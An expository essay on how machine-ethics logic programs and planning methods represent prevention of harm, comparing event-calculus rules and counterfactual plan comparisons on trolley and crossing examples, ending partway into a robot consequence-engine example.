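# How Moral Reasoning Programs Represent the Prevention of Harm

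## Permissibility, causal models and the idea of prevention

A moral reasoning program takes a formal description of a situation and a moral principle, and returns a verdict on each action open to an agent. Researchers in machine ethics build such programs partly because autonomous machines now make decisions that can hurt people. Writing a moral theory as code also exposes where the theory is vague. An action is *permissible* if the principle in use does not forbid it. A permissible action need not be required, and the same principle may permit several alternatives.

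Many acts are good because they prevent harm, such as a patient dying or a car hitting someone. To credit an act with preventing harm, a program has to establish that the harm would have happened without the act. It cannot establish this from a list of what actually happened.

### What goes in and what comes out

The procedures in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, take a starting state, the available actions, the agent's goal, a number for how good or bad each action and fact is, a plan and a principle. They determine whether the principle permits the plan.

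*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) divides moral reasoning among four models. An action model takes the actions performed and produces a trace, the record of which events occurred and which facts held at each moment. A causal model derives causal relations from the trace. These two models contain no ethics. A model of the Good then rates events as good or bad, and a model of the Right uses the causal relations and ratings to produce verdicts.

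The separation is a reaction to earlier code. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had programmed two trolley dilemmas by writing the label "intentional killing" into the rule for one outcome and "non-intentional killing" into the rule for the other. A further rule forbade intentional killing, and the program gave the right verdicts. But Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, object that the programmer had already done the moral reasoning. The labels did not follow from the facts of the case, and each new dilemma needed a new program with new labels.

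When the world model is neutral, a researcher can change the moral principle without changing the facts. In the 2017 framework, a doctor chooses among three experimental treatments, each given to 100 patients. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20. Beta cures 30 and kills 25. Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of the cures depend on organs from the patients who died. If curing is good and killing is bad, act utilitarianism (choose whatever has the best overall consequences) permits only Gamma, while a flat rule against killing forbids all three. The doctrine of double effect, explained in the next part, permits only Beta.

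Berreby and colleagues then replaced the account of the Good with one on which any event that involves people and respects their right to life counts as good. Now the 65 patients whom Alpha leaves unchanged count in its favour, and double effect permits Alpha, a treatment that kills more people than it cures. The result is strange, but anyone can see which module produced it, which the old labels would have hidden.

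### Switch, Footbridge and double effect

The standard test cases are two stories. In *Switch*, a runaway train is heading for five workmen on the track. An agent can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In *Footbridge*, there is no switch, but the agent can push a large man off a bridge over the track. The train will kill him and stop, and the five will live. Most people accept throwing the switch and reject pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

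The doctrine of double effect offers an explanation. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, and it applies to acts with both a good and a bad effect. Such an act is permissible if it meets four conditions:

1. The act itself, apart from its effects, is morally good or indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
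4. The good effect is weighty enough to justify allowing the bad one.

Throwing the switch meets the conditions. The death on the side track does not help save the five, who would also survive if the side track were empty. Pushing the man fails the third condition because the train stops only by hitting him, and on most readings it fails the second for the same reason. Writing a program that can test whether a harm is a means is a separate, hard problem.

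Programmers adapt these conditions in different ways. Berreby and colleagues merge the second and third into one rule because they hold that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. Lindner and colleagues have five conditions because they check separately whether the agent intends something good and whether the agent intends anything bad. For the first condition, the modeller must stipulate whether the act itself is bad. Berreby and colleagues treat pushing, taken by itself, as indifferent, while Lindner and colleagues mark it as bad, so Footbridge fails two conditions in their model.

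The doctrine permits a harmful side effect only if the good achieved justifies it, though people often misread it as permitting any unintended harm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a potentially lethal dose of opiates. The death would be unintended, but relieving the pain does not justify the risk.

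Philosophers also dispute whether the doctrine explains the trolley judgements. Some consequentialists regard the reluctance to push as irrational, and Judith Jarvis Thomson came to think that a bystander should not throw the switch either. Joshua Knobe's experiments raise a different problem, which affects the design of programs. They suggest that people's moral view of a result influences whether they describe it as intended or as a side effect. If so, a person may call the footbridge death a "means" because pushing already seems wrong to them, in which case the doctrine does not explain their judgement. This makes the complaint about Pereira and Saptawijaya's labels more serious, because a program can test the doctrine only if it works out what is a means from facts that do not already include a moral judgement.

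### A car at a crossing

A small example introduces the formal vocabulary. A car is moving towards a crossing where a pedestrian is standing, and the driver can brake.

A *fluent* is a property of the world that can change over time. This example has three: the car is moving, the car is at the crossing, and the pedestrian is on the crossing. An *action* happens only if an agent performs it, and the only action here is braking. An *automatic event* happens as soon as its conditions hold, without anyone choosing it. The car's advance and the collision are both automatic events. The fluents that must hold before an event can happen are its *preconditions*, and the fluents that it makes true or false are its *effects*. The collision has all three fluents as preconditions. The only effect of braking is that the car is no longer moving.

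| | Time 0 | Time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver does not brake | Car moving, pedestrian on crossing. The car advances. | Car moving and at the crossing, pedestrian on crossing. The collision occurs. |
| Driver brakes | Car moving, pedestrian on crossing. The car advances and the driver brakes. | Car at the crossing but stationary, pedestrian on crossing. No collision. |

A *logic program* states all this as rules of the form "this holds if those hold". One rule makes the collision occur at a given time if its preconditions hold at that time. Another makes a fluent persist unless some event has ended it. To evaluate "unless", the program treats a statement as false when no rule supports it, so it may withdraw a conclusion once someone adds a fact. An *answer set* is a collection of statements that satisfies every rule and contains only statements the rules support. Each answer set describes one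 complete way the story can go. If the program leaves open whether the driver brakes, it has two answer sets, one for each row of the table.

A further rule produces the verdicts by discarding any answer set that contains an impermissible action. Berreby and colleagues put the switch and the man on the bridge into a single scene and required the agent either to use the switch or to push the man. The rule left only the answer set in which the agent used the switch.

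Other researchers write the same case as a *structural equation*, a formula that fixes the value of one variable from the values of its causes. Let *B* be 1 if the driver brakes, *P* be 1 if a pedestrian is on the crossing, and *C* be 1 if there is a collision. Then

*C* = *P* × (1 − *B*).

With *P* = 1 and *B* = 1, there is no collision. To find out what would have happened without the braking, we set *B* to 0 and leave *P* unchanged. *C* then becomes 1, meaning there is a collision. A claim about what would have happened if something had been different is called a *counterfactual*. Structural equations make counterfactuals easy to compute. But Berreby and colleagues prefer the event calculus, a logic of how events start and end conditions called fluents, because it distinguishes conditions from changes and acting from failing to act.

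The simplest counterfactual theory of causation is the *but-for test*, under which X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, calls it the simple theory and notes that it faces counterexamples from two sides. In a well-known counterexample, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy stands by, ready to throw a second rock if she does not. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, so the test wrongly implies that she did not break it.

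Berreby and colleagues avoid the problem by checking only whether an event actually brought about the fluent in question, regardless of what might have done so in its place. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and Bourgne, 2022) instead uses Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. Suzy's throw also counts as a cause under this test.

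### A working definition of prevention

An act or event prevents a harm when three things are true:

1. The harm was on its way. Everything else that it needed was in place.
2. The act removed something that the harm needed, either directly or at an earlier link in the chain leading to it.
3. The harm did not occur.

This follows the definition that Berreby and colleagues gave in 2015. They intend the first part to guarantee that the harm would have happened without the act, but it does so only if nothing else would have stopped the harm. Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, includes the counterfactual in the definition. A prevented B if A occurred, B did not, A interacted with some process already under way, and without A the source of that process would have caused B. He offers this as a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, since some preventions are less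 direct.

Braking at the crossing satisfies all three parts. If there is no pedestrian, the driver still brakes, the car stops, and there is no collision, so the second and third parts hold. The first does not, because there was nobody to hit. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, use almost this example to explain why their rules check an event's remaining preconditions. The check matters because the doctrine's fourth condition counts a prevented harm as a good effect to be weighed against the bad ones. Without it, a program could permit a driver to swerve into a cyclist by counting the protection of a nonexistent pedestrian as a benefit.

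*Reducing* a harm does not satisfy the third part. If the driver brakes late and hits the pedestrian at walking pace, the collision has still occurred. The driver may well have prevented a death, but the program can report that only if the modeller listed the death as a separate event with its own preconditions, such as a high speed.

For the same reason, delaying a harm does not count as preventing it. Under the 2015 rules, an event counts as having happened if it occurs at any moment of the run, so a collision that comes two steps late has not been prevented. But if the run ends before the delayed harm occurs, the rules count the harm as prevented, so the result depends on the length of the run.

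An agent *allows* a harm when the harm occurs and the agent did not do something that would have prevented it. Dowe defines this kind of omission in terms of prevention, so any fault in a program's account of prevention carries over to its account of allowing.

In their 2018 paper, Berreby and colleagues reserve "prevents" for automatic events and use other terms for people's choices. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, they hold that Pat caused the harm and John only *enabled* Pat's act. A friend who left Pat no opportunity by hiding Sam's whereabouts would have *excluded* the act. They treat acts separately because nobody fully controls what another person decides, although ordinary speech uses "prevent" for both acts and automatic events.

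### Why the trace is not enough

Suppose the driver did not brake. A program can find what caused the collision by working through the trace, which records every link. The car advanced and so reached the crossing, which was a precondition of the collision, and the collision occurred.

When the driver brakes, the record contains the braking, a stationary car and a pedestrian. It does not contain the collision or anything else that did not happen. To identify the collision as the event prevented, the program has to infer from its rules that the collision would have occurred, because a moving car would have met the remaining preconditions. Berreby and colleagues describe this as representing "possible, but untrue worlds", and they fault earlier work in the field for ignoring prevention or treating it as another kind of causation.

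Philosophy distinguishes causation from prevention less sharply than code does. In the theories surveyed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), "A caused C" means something like "without A, C would not have occurred", so causation, like prevention, requires a claim about what did not happen. In programs that define causes by the links actually completed in a run, only prevention requires such a claim.

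According to *The Absent Relata Problem*, preventers bring about non-occurrences, and if those are effects, then some effects are absences. Dowe rejects this. He holds that real causation needs a physical process from cause to effect, and that prevention is only "quasi-causation", a fact about causation that would have taken place. He admits that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Holding someone's head under water looks like a clear case of causing death, yet it works by preventing oxygen from reaching her. He also grants that quasi-causation arguably bears on moral responsibility in the same way as causation, so a builder of moral reasoning programs can probably leave the metaphysics open, though the program still has to make the extra inference about what would have happened otherwise.

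That inference also needs a decision about which alternative to consider. David Lewis chose the possible world closest to the actual one, reached by the smallest departure from its laws. In *Would-Cause Semantics* (2009), Dowe argues that this fails when the question adds an event instead of removing one. Suppose a patient died because a doctor did not operate, and the doctor was on a golfing holiday while the patient was shopping in Paris. Getting both into the operating theatre at the last minute takes several miracles, so the closest world may be one where the doctor never went on holiday and much else differs too. Structural equations avoid this difficulty because the modeller sets one variable and holds its other causes fixed. Judging a prevention is easier than judging a failure to prevent, because it mostly requires removing an act rather than adding one.

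### Permissible acts and responsibility for outcomes

Permissibility is a property of an act under a principle, while responsibility is a relation between an agent and an outcome and comes in degrees. The agent in Switch acts permissibly according to double effect but is still responsible for a death. Someone who watches a child drown did not, on most accounts, cause the drowning, but people still hold them responsible. Sarmiento and colleagues describe moral responsibility as closely tied to causality but not limited to it.

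Judging whether an act is permissible and judging how responsible the agent is require different computations. To assess responsibility, Berreby and colleagues first establish that an act caused or prevented something. They then ask whether the outcome would have been the same without the act, whether anything else could have produced it, and whether it was bound to happen whatever anyone did. They treat inevitability as tending to lessen responsibility, as when a driver hits a jaywalker on a highway where the next car would certainly have done so. They also recognize that inevitability does not always excuse the agent. A mob member who commits a murder is still to blame even if another member would have done it instead. The four conditions of double effect include none of these questions, so the answers can change how responsible an agent is without changing whether the act is judged permissible.

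## Deriving prevention from a record of events

When a driver brakes in time, the trace contains no collision, so a program has to work out from its rules that there would have been one otherwise. The obvious method is to run the story twice, with and without the braking, and compare the results. Berreby and colleagues considered this in 2015 but decided against it because a rule can use only the statements in its own answer set. Comparing two versions of the story therefore takes a second program that processes the finished answer sets.

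The alternative uses only one run. The event calculus already lists each event's preconditions and effects, so a program can use them to reconstruct how a harm would have come about, even if it did not occur in that run. The reconstruction also gives the causal path, which can be used to judge responsibility.

Their definition, paraphrased earlier, sets three conditions for an event E1 to prevent an event E2:

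- (a) E1 ends a fluent that E2 needs, or that some earlier event in the chain leading to E2 needs.
- (b) All the other preconditions of E2 hold.
- (c) E2 does not occur.

Condition (a) allows the preventer to break the chain at any link. For example, draining a train's fuel tank can prevent a crash a mile down the line, even though fuel is not one of the crash's own preconditions. Condition (b) is meant to guarantee that E2 would otherwise have happened. Condition (c) covers cases where the harm still happens by another route. For example, nobody has prevented the crash if the train goes round a loop and hits the same five people.

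### The five rules

The program needs five rules to apply this definition.

`HypConsequence` records what could lead to what, even if none of it happened. A fluent leads to every event that has it as a precondition, an event leads to each of its effects, and the rule joins these links into chains of any length. The program's rule for actual consequences also requires that the event occurred and that the fluent held.

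If an event ends a fluent, `TransTerminates` applies to that fluent and to every fluent that the ended fluent could have led to.

`NotPrevents` guards against *idle prevention*, which is credit for stopping something that was not going to happen. It applies to E1 and E2 when E1 trans-terminates one precondition of E2 and another precondition is missing at some time in the run, unless E1 trans-terminates that one too. The braking example needs this exception because the car has not reached the crossing at time 0, so one precondition of the collision is missing. The car can reach the crossing only if it is moving, so braking trans-terminates this precondition as well, and its absence does not rule out crediting the driver with prevention.

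`Happens` holds for any event that occurs at any time in the run.

`Prevents` combines the other four. E1 prevents E2 if E1 occurs, E1 trans-terminates a precondition of E2, `NotPrevents` does not apply to the pair, and E2 never happens.

### Switch

Berreby and colleagues number the sections of track. The train starts on section 0 of the main track ("main 0"). The five workmen are on main 4, one person is on section 3 of the side track ("side 3"), and a man stands on the bridge. Throwing the switch has two effects: the train is no longer on main 0, and it is on side 0.

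Two kinds of event happen automatically. In a *run*, the train moves from its section to the next one. A *crash* can occur when a train and a group of people are on the same section. It kills the people and stops the train. A crash has *priority* over a run, so if both are possible at the same moment, only the crash occurs, and the trace lists the run as "overtaken".

Most fluents stay true until an event ends them, but the train's position is *non-inertial*. It holds for only one moment unless an event puts the train there again. If nobody acts, the train reaches main 4 at time 4 and hits the five.

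The printed trace for the switch runs as follows.

| Time | Where the train is | What occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Main 0 | The agent throws the switch. The train runs on from main 0. |
| 1 | Main 1 and side 0 | The train runs on from side 0. The run from main 1 is overtaken. |
| 2 | Side 1 | The train runs on. |
| 3 | Side 2 | The train runs on. |
| 4 | Side 3 | The train hits the one person. The next run is overtaken. |

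The program reaches its conclusion about the five in four steps:

1. The switch ends the fluent "the train is on main 0".
2. A train on main 0 could run to main 1, from there to main 2, and so on to main 4. The switch therefore trans-terminates "the train is on main 4".
3. The crash into the five needs the train on main 4 and the five on main 4. The five are there throughout, so `NotPrevents` does not apply.
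4. The crash into the five never happens.

So the switch prevents the crash into the five. The two guards are why the trace lists no other crash as prevented. The switch also keeps the train away from main 2, where it could have hit the man from the bridge. But he never leaves the bridge, so `NotPrevents` applies.

Without `Happens`, the program would reach a stranger conclusion, that throwing the switch prevents the death it causes. A train on main 0 is a precondition for throwing the switch, and throwing the switch puts the train on the side track. One hypothetical chain therefore leads from main 0, through the switch, to the crash into the one person. Throwing the switch ends "the train is on main 0", which breaks the chain at its start. The program doesn't count this as prevention because the death happens.

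Adding an empty wagon to side 1 removes that protection. The train hits the wagon and stops before reaching the person, who is on side 3 throughout. Under the 2015 rules, throwing the switch now counts as preventing the train from hitting that person, even though the person was in no danger until the agent threw the switch.

### A train on two tracks

In the printed trace, the train is on both tracks at time 1. The switch and the run from main 0 both require the train to be on main 0, and both occur at time 0. The switch puts the train on side 0, and the run puts it on main 1.

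A priority then determines which track the train takes. At time 1, runs from side 0 and main 1 are both possible, but only the run from side 0 occurs. The train's position on main 1 then ceases to hold, so from time 2 the train is only on the side track. The one priority that Berreby and colleagues print ranks crash above run, which cannot explain this result because there is nobody to hit on either section. Their full program must contain another priority, presumably one that ranks runs on the side track above runs on the main track.

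The program's printed answer is right, but it depends on a line of the model that has no influence on where the train goes. The program counts the switch as preventing the crash because the switch ends the fluent "the train is on main 0". The train has already moved on to main 1, and that fluent would have ended anyway. If a modeller deleted the line, the train would still take the side track and the five would still live. But the switch would no longer end any fluent, so the program would output that nothing prevented the crash.

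Giving the switch priority over the run from main 0 would not fix this under the 2015 rules, which treat an action as possible whenever its preconditions hold. The switch would block the run whenever it was available, even if nobody threw it. Since the train's position lasts only one moment, the train would then be on no section of track. In the 2018 version an action is possible only if the agent performs it, so a modeller could use this priority to keep a diverted train on one track.

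### Footbridge

In the other run, the agent pushes the man onto main 2 at time 0. The train moves to main 1 and then to main 2, where it hits him at time 2. The crash overtakes the event that would have moved the train further.

The push's only effect in the model is to put the man on main 2. It ends no fluent, so it cannot trans-terminate anything, and the program does not list it as a preventer. The crash into the man ends the fluent "the train is on main 2". From main 2 the train could have run to main 3 and main 4. The five are on main 4 throughout, and the train never hits them. So the crash into the man prevents the crash into the five.

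The program thus distinguishes the cases without a label such as "intentional killing". In Switch, the agent's act is the preventer, and the death on the side track does not help save anyone. In Footbridge, the act causes a death, and the fatal crash is the preventer. The program needs this information to apply the double-effect rules, which depend on whether a harm is a means.

The result depends on how the modeller divides the story into events. Hitting the man and stopping the train are effects of a single event here, so the program cannot separate the event that kills him from the event that saves the five.

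### Four relations instead of two

Berreby and colleagues left prevention out of their 2017 framework, whose causal model derives only consequences. Its rules can establish that the push caused the crash into the man, but they have no relation to express that the crash saved the five. Berreby and colleagues brought prevention back in 2018 as one of four relations.

| | The chain ends in an automatic event | The chain ends in someone's choice |
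|---|---|---|
| An event makes a precondition true | *Causes* | *Enables* |
| An event ends a precondition | *Prevents* | *Excludes* |

Only the end of the chain determines which column applies. The chain can start with an action, an automatic event or an omission, which the 2018 model also treats as an event.

A person's choice gets its own column because the inference behind prevention does not work for it. An automatic event occurs once its preconditions hold, unless another event overtakes it. If the only missing precondition is one that an act removed, the program can infer that the event would otherwise have occurred. An action also needs a decision, and in this model the decision depends on no preconditions. Suppose a friend hides Sam from Pat. If Pat had found Sam, Pat might have attacked or walked away. Preconditions do not determine which, so the program can establish only that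 Pat never had the choice.

The third condition therefore requires only that an automatic event not occur, but it requires that an excluded action never become available. If Pat finds Sam and walks away, nobody has excluded the attack, because Pat could have carried it out. An event that excludes an action also excludes the decision not to perform it, so Pat gets no credit for sparing someone Pat could not find.

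Enabling separates the two people's responsibility in a similar way. According to Berreby and colleagues, someone who knowingly hands an alcoholic a cocktail has done something blameworthy even if the alcoholic doesn't drink it. The alcoholic may deserve praise, but that does not excuse the person who offered the drink. Later work by Sarmiento and colleagues keeps the distinction and connects it with the difference between euthanasia and assisted suicide. A doctor who injects a lethal drug causes the death, while a doctor who supplies the drug enables the patient's own act.

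### Why only causing is transitive

A relation is *transitive* if it holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. Berreby and colleagues make only causing transitive, so if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. They also let a cause take on its effect's other relations, so if A causes B and B prevents C, then A prevents C.

Berreby and colleagues refuse to do the same for enabling, because that would require them to take a philosophical position. If a nurse unlocks a cabinet and a doctor takes from it a drug that prevents a patient's death, they would have to decide whether the nurse also prevented the death or did something else, which they call "enabling to prevent". The same issue divides philosophers of law. Michael Moore, like H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, holds that someone who merely enables another person's wrong does not cause it, while John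 Gardner holds that an accomplice does. Berreby and colleagues show that their program can be made to match Gardner's view by adding the rule that an event causes an outcome if it enables an act that causes the outcome.

Two preventions cannot form a chain within one run, because if A prevents B, then B does not occur and so cannot prevent anything.

Stopping the chain at a person's choice can make a program miss lives that an act has saved. Suppose a friend hides Sam from Pat, who would otherwise have shot Sam, and the wound would have led automatically to Sam's death. Hiding Sam excludes the shot. But the hypothetical chains in the 2018 rules pass only through automatic events, so they end at Pat's decision. The rules therefore don't connect hiding Sam with the death that did not happen, and the friend gets no credit for preventing it. The 2015 chains passed through actions too, so those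 rules could give the friend credit. The 2018 restriction does correct the case of the wagon on the side track, because the chain can no longer run through the switch.

The 2018 text and its code treat Footbridge differently. According to the text, the push causes the crash into the man, that crash prevents the one into the five, and so the push also prevents the crash into the five. But the printed rule for passing relations along covers only causing and enabling, so under that rule the push still does not count as a preventer, as in 2015. A programmer who follows the text instead of the printed rule will therefore credit the agent directly with saving the five.

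### When must the other preconditions hold?

Condition (b) requires the other preconditions of the harm to hold but does not specify when. The two versions of the program settle this in opposite ways.

In the 2015 program, `NotPrevents` rules out prevention if another precondition is absent at any time in the run, unless the preventer accounts for the absence. This works in Switch because the five stand on main 4 throughout, but it fails in simple rescues. Suppose a passer-by at the crossing pulls the pedestrian back at time 0. The car has not yet reached the crossing, so a precondition of the collision is missing, and the rescue does not affect where the car is. `NotPrevents` therefore applies, and pulling the pedestrian out of the way does not count as preventing the collision, although braking does.

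The 2018 program replaces this guard with a rule called `relevant`, which requires only one moment after the act when no other precondition is missing, again apart from those the act itself trans-terminates. At time 1 the car is moving and at the crossing, and only the pedestrian is absent, so the program now credits the passer-by.

The difference is clearest when a pedestrian walks onto the track late. In this version of the Switch scene, one pedestrian replaces the five workmen, and the run lasts ten steps. The agent throws the switch at time 0. If it had not, the train would have reached main 4 at time 4.

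| When the pedestrian is on main 4 | Would the train have hit the pedestrian? | Prevented under the 2015 rules? | Prevented under the 2018 rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From time 2 onwards | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only until time 2 | No | No | Yes |
| From time 8 onwards | No | No | Yes |
| Never | No | No | No |

A pedestrian who arrives at time 2 and stays would have died. The 2015 rules miss this because the pedestrian was absent at time 0, while the 2018 rules handle it correctly. But the 2018 rules also credit the switch with saving someone who left the track before the train could arrive, and someone who wandered onto it long after the train would have passed. They handle the empty road that Berreby and colleagues had in mind, but they do not check whether the person would have been on the track when the train came through.

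Neither rule can be made more accurate without the time at which the harm would have occurred, and the hypothetical chains contain no times. They record that a train on main 0 could lead to a train on main 4, but not that it would take four steps. A correct guard would check whether the pedestrian is on main 4 at time 4. The program has to trace the train along a route it did not take to find that time.

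The guards also check only the preconditions of the harm itself. Suppose the rails on main 2 are missing, so a train cannot run beyond that point and the five on main 4 are safe whatever the agent does. The guards are still satisfied, because a train on main 0 is linked to a train on main 4 and the five are in place. Since the crash does not happen, both versions report that the switch prevented it.

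### The objection that the method is syntactic

Lindner and colleagues object that the 2015 program does not use counterfactual reasoning. It decides what causes what by what they call "simple syntactical means", taking causal relations directly from the written preconditions and effects without working out what would have happened otherwise. Their own method removes actions or effects from a plan and traces the plan again.

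This is a weak criticism of how the program identifies causes, because counterfactual tests have well-known failures of their own. Sarmiento and colleagues describe two factories that discharge wastewater into a lake at the same time. Either discharge alone would pollute the lake too much for the local drinking-water plant to treat. The village loses its water, but it would have lost it even if only one factory had discharged. The but-for test therefore implies that neither factory caused the harm. Sarmiento and colleagues point out that earlier programs by Lindner and his co-authors use this test. A method that follows completed links from the discharges to the damage avoids the problem.

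The objection is much stronger for prevention. Berreby and colleagues say that condition (b) guarantees a counterfactual claim, that the harm would have happened without the preventer. The examples of the late pedestrian and the missing rails show that their rules do not guarantee this. The rules establish that the model contains a path to the harm and that the preventer broke it somewhere, but not that the train would have travelled the whole path or that anyone would have been there when it arrived.

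A program should still take some account of the path, however. If it only compares what happens with and without the agent's act, it finds in both Switch and Footbridge that one person dies and five live because of what the agent did. It can't tell that the death saves the five in Footbridge but not in Switch. Lindner and colleagues detect this difference by deleting individual effects as well as whole actions, but a long plan then requires considering many combinations of deletions.

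Lindner and colleagues cite only the 2015 paper. By 2018, Berreby and colleagues had added tests that compare alternative runs. They apply these tests only to pairs of events that the single-run rules have already linked, which saves computation. This makes the generous 2018 guard easier to defend. If the program wrongly concludes that the switch saved a pedestrian who arrived at time 8, a comparison with the run in which nobody throws the switch can expose the error. The tests are not applied to preventions that the single-run rules miss, as happens when the friend hides Sam.

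## Deriving prevention by comparing the available actions

To find out whether a train would have hit the workmen, a program can rerun the model without the act that diverted the train. The train then moves step by step along its original track, and the program checks who is there when it arrives. Before the rerun, the program needs a description of what the agent does instead and what everyone else does.

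### Removing actions from a plan

Lindner and colleagues use the format of automated planning, in which software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A state gives each variable one value, such as "lever = left". A plan lists the agent's actions, one for each time step. All other changes come from events, which occur at fixed times if their preconditions hold. The agent can always choose the *empty action*, which has no preconditions and changes nothing.

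To test what an action contributed, they replace it with the empty action and trace the plan again. This can make later actions impossible, and a plan with an impossible step normally has no outcome. In these counterfactual runs, the program therefore skips any action whose preconditions no longer hold and continues with the next one.

They use the but-for test to decide whether an action causes a harm. They give no matching definition of prevention, but their method yields one if we reverse the test. This is a reconstruction, not a definition from their paper:

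*A plan prevents a harmful fact if the fact is false in the plan's final state, but true in the final state of some version of the plan in which the empty action replaces one or more of the actions.*

If replacing a single action is enough to make the harm occur, that action prevents the harm by itself. The definition allows several actions to be replaced together because a driver may both brake and swerve when either would have prevented the harm. Replacing only one of them would suggest that neither mattered, since the other would still prevent the harm.

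In their model of Switch, the lever starts on the right, which sends the tram towards the five. Pulling the lever moves it to the other side. The tram advances at times 1 and 2.

| Time | The agent pulls the lever | The empty action replaces the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lever moves to the left. | The lever stays on the right. |
| 1 | The tram enters the left track. | The tram enters the right track. |
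| 2 | The tram hits the one man. | The tram hits the five. |
| Final state | One dead, five alive | One alive, five dead |

The five are dead only in the right-hand column, so pulling the lever prevents their deaths. By the same comparison, it causes the one man's death. If the agent pulls the lever a step later, the tram has already entered the right track and the five die, so the late pull does not count as prevention.

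This method also handles the cases that the single-run rules got wrong. If the rails are missing, the five survive in both runs. If a pedestrian wanders onto the track at time 8, long after the train would have passed, the pedestrian also survives in both runs. Lindner and colleagues also extend a short plan with empty actions until the last scheduled event, so a late harm still counts.

However, because only the final state matters, healing can count as prevention. If a surgeon repairs a wound, the operation "prevents" a wound that the patient already had, because the wound is absent at the end and would have been present without the operation. A modeller can avoid this by adding a special fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true forever, a device that Lindner and colleagues suggest for a related purpose.

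The result also depends on how much of the plan we remove. Suppose someone lights a fire in a house and then puts it out before it spreads. If we remove only the second action, the house burns down, so under the reconstructed definition the plan prevents the destruction of the house. If we remove both actions, there is no fire and nothing to prevent. Crediting the act of putting out the fire would be reasonable, but a program that judges the whole plan should compare it with a run in which the agent takes neither action.

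When we remove one action, the others go ahead as planned even when they no longer make sense. Suppose the tram sets off two steps later than in the published model, and the agent first pulls the lever three times. The lever moves left, then right, then left again, and the five live. If we remove only the second pull, the third moves the lever to the right and the five die. The second pull therefore counts as preventing their deaths, although it set the lever to send the tram towards them. A real agent who had left out the second pull would have had no reason to make the third.

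The printed formula for skipped actions also seems to contain a slip. When an action is impossible, the formula copies the previous state unchanged and leaves out any events scheduled for that moment. Suppose a lifeguard fetches a rope and throws it to a swimmer, who will otherwise drown at time 2. Without the fetching, the throw is impossible. Read literally, the formula skips the drowning along with the throw, so fetching the rope doesn't count as preventing it. A programmer can fix this by treating an impossible action as an empty action, during which scheduled events still happen.

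### The tree of simulations

In the tests they added in 2018, Berreby and colleagues examine only choices, meaning actions and omissions, because they are interested in what agents are responsible for.

For each choice in the original run, the program creates a new run that reverses it. An action becomes an omission, and an omission becomes the action that the agent omitted, since every omission in the model corresponds to one action. The other actions from the original run still happen if they are possible. If the reversal creates new options, nobody takes them.

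The program then creates further runs in which people do take the new options, and continues until it has covered every combination of choices. The runs form a tree with the original run at its root.

In their example, Paul comes across a car wreck with an injured driver. He gives first aid at time 1, takes the driver to safety at time 2 and calls for help at time 3, and the driver recovers fully. The name of each alternative run records when its choices differ:

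- s1: Paul does not give first aid, and the driver dies.
- s2: Paul gives first aid but does not take the driver to safety.
- s3: Paul does both but does not call for help. The driver recovers only partly.
- s35: As in s3, but at time 5 Paul helps the driver with muscle rehabilitation, and the driver recovers fully.

Berreby and colleagues define four tests on this tree. The table applies them to first aid as an act that prevents the driver's death. Every run in the comparison is identical to the original until the act.

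| Property | When it holds for an act that prevents a harm | First aid |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | The harm occurs if we reverse the act and keep everyone's other actions where possible. | Yes. The driver dies in s1. |
| Cruciality | The harm occurs in every run without the act. | Yes. The only such run is s1. |
| Extrinsic necessity | The harm occurs in no run without the act, so it would have been avoided anyway. | No, because of s1. |
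| Elicited necessity | The harm occurs in no run with the act, so the act guarantees that it is avoided. | It depends on s2. |

The last answer is open because Berreby and colleagues do not specify what happens to the driver in s2. If the driver survives on first aid alone, first aid guarantees survival. If the driver dies at the roadside, first aid does not guarantee survival, which also depends on Paul's decision to move the driver.

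Validity and cruciality give the same answer for first aid but different answers for the call. Without the call, the driver recovers only partly in s3, so the full recovery depends on it. But the driver also recovers fully in s35, so the call was not crucial. This is a case of causing rather than preventing, but the logic is the same. Their example of a crucial prevention is a doctor who notices that a patient has started using drugs and stops it early, when nobody else could have noticed. If any of the patient's relatives could have done the same, the doctor was not crucial.

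A crucial act is always counterfactually valid, but an act whose outcome was extrinsically necessary never is. Berreby and colleagues expect validity, cruciality and elicited necessity to increase an agent's responsibility. Extrinsic necessity tends to lessen it, as with the jaywalker on the highway.

These tests don't account for how likely each possibility is. A single possible run in which a distant cousin notices the drug use is enough to make the doctor non-crucial, even if the cousin almost never visits. Berreby and colleagues leave uncertainty to later work.

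### Robots that simulate before they move

A robot has to compare its possible actions quickly enough to act on the result. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe a *consequence engine*, a simulator that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and predicts how each possible movement would affect the robot and anyone nearby. According to an article on Robohub, a robotics website, the engine inhibits bad actions but does not choose what the robot does.

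In one example, a person is walking towards a hole. Each outcome gets a danger score, where 0 is safe, 4 is a low-speed collision and 10 is a fall into the hole.

| Robot's movement | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

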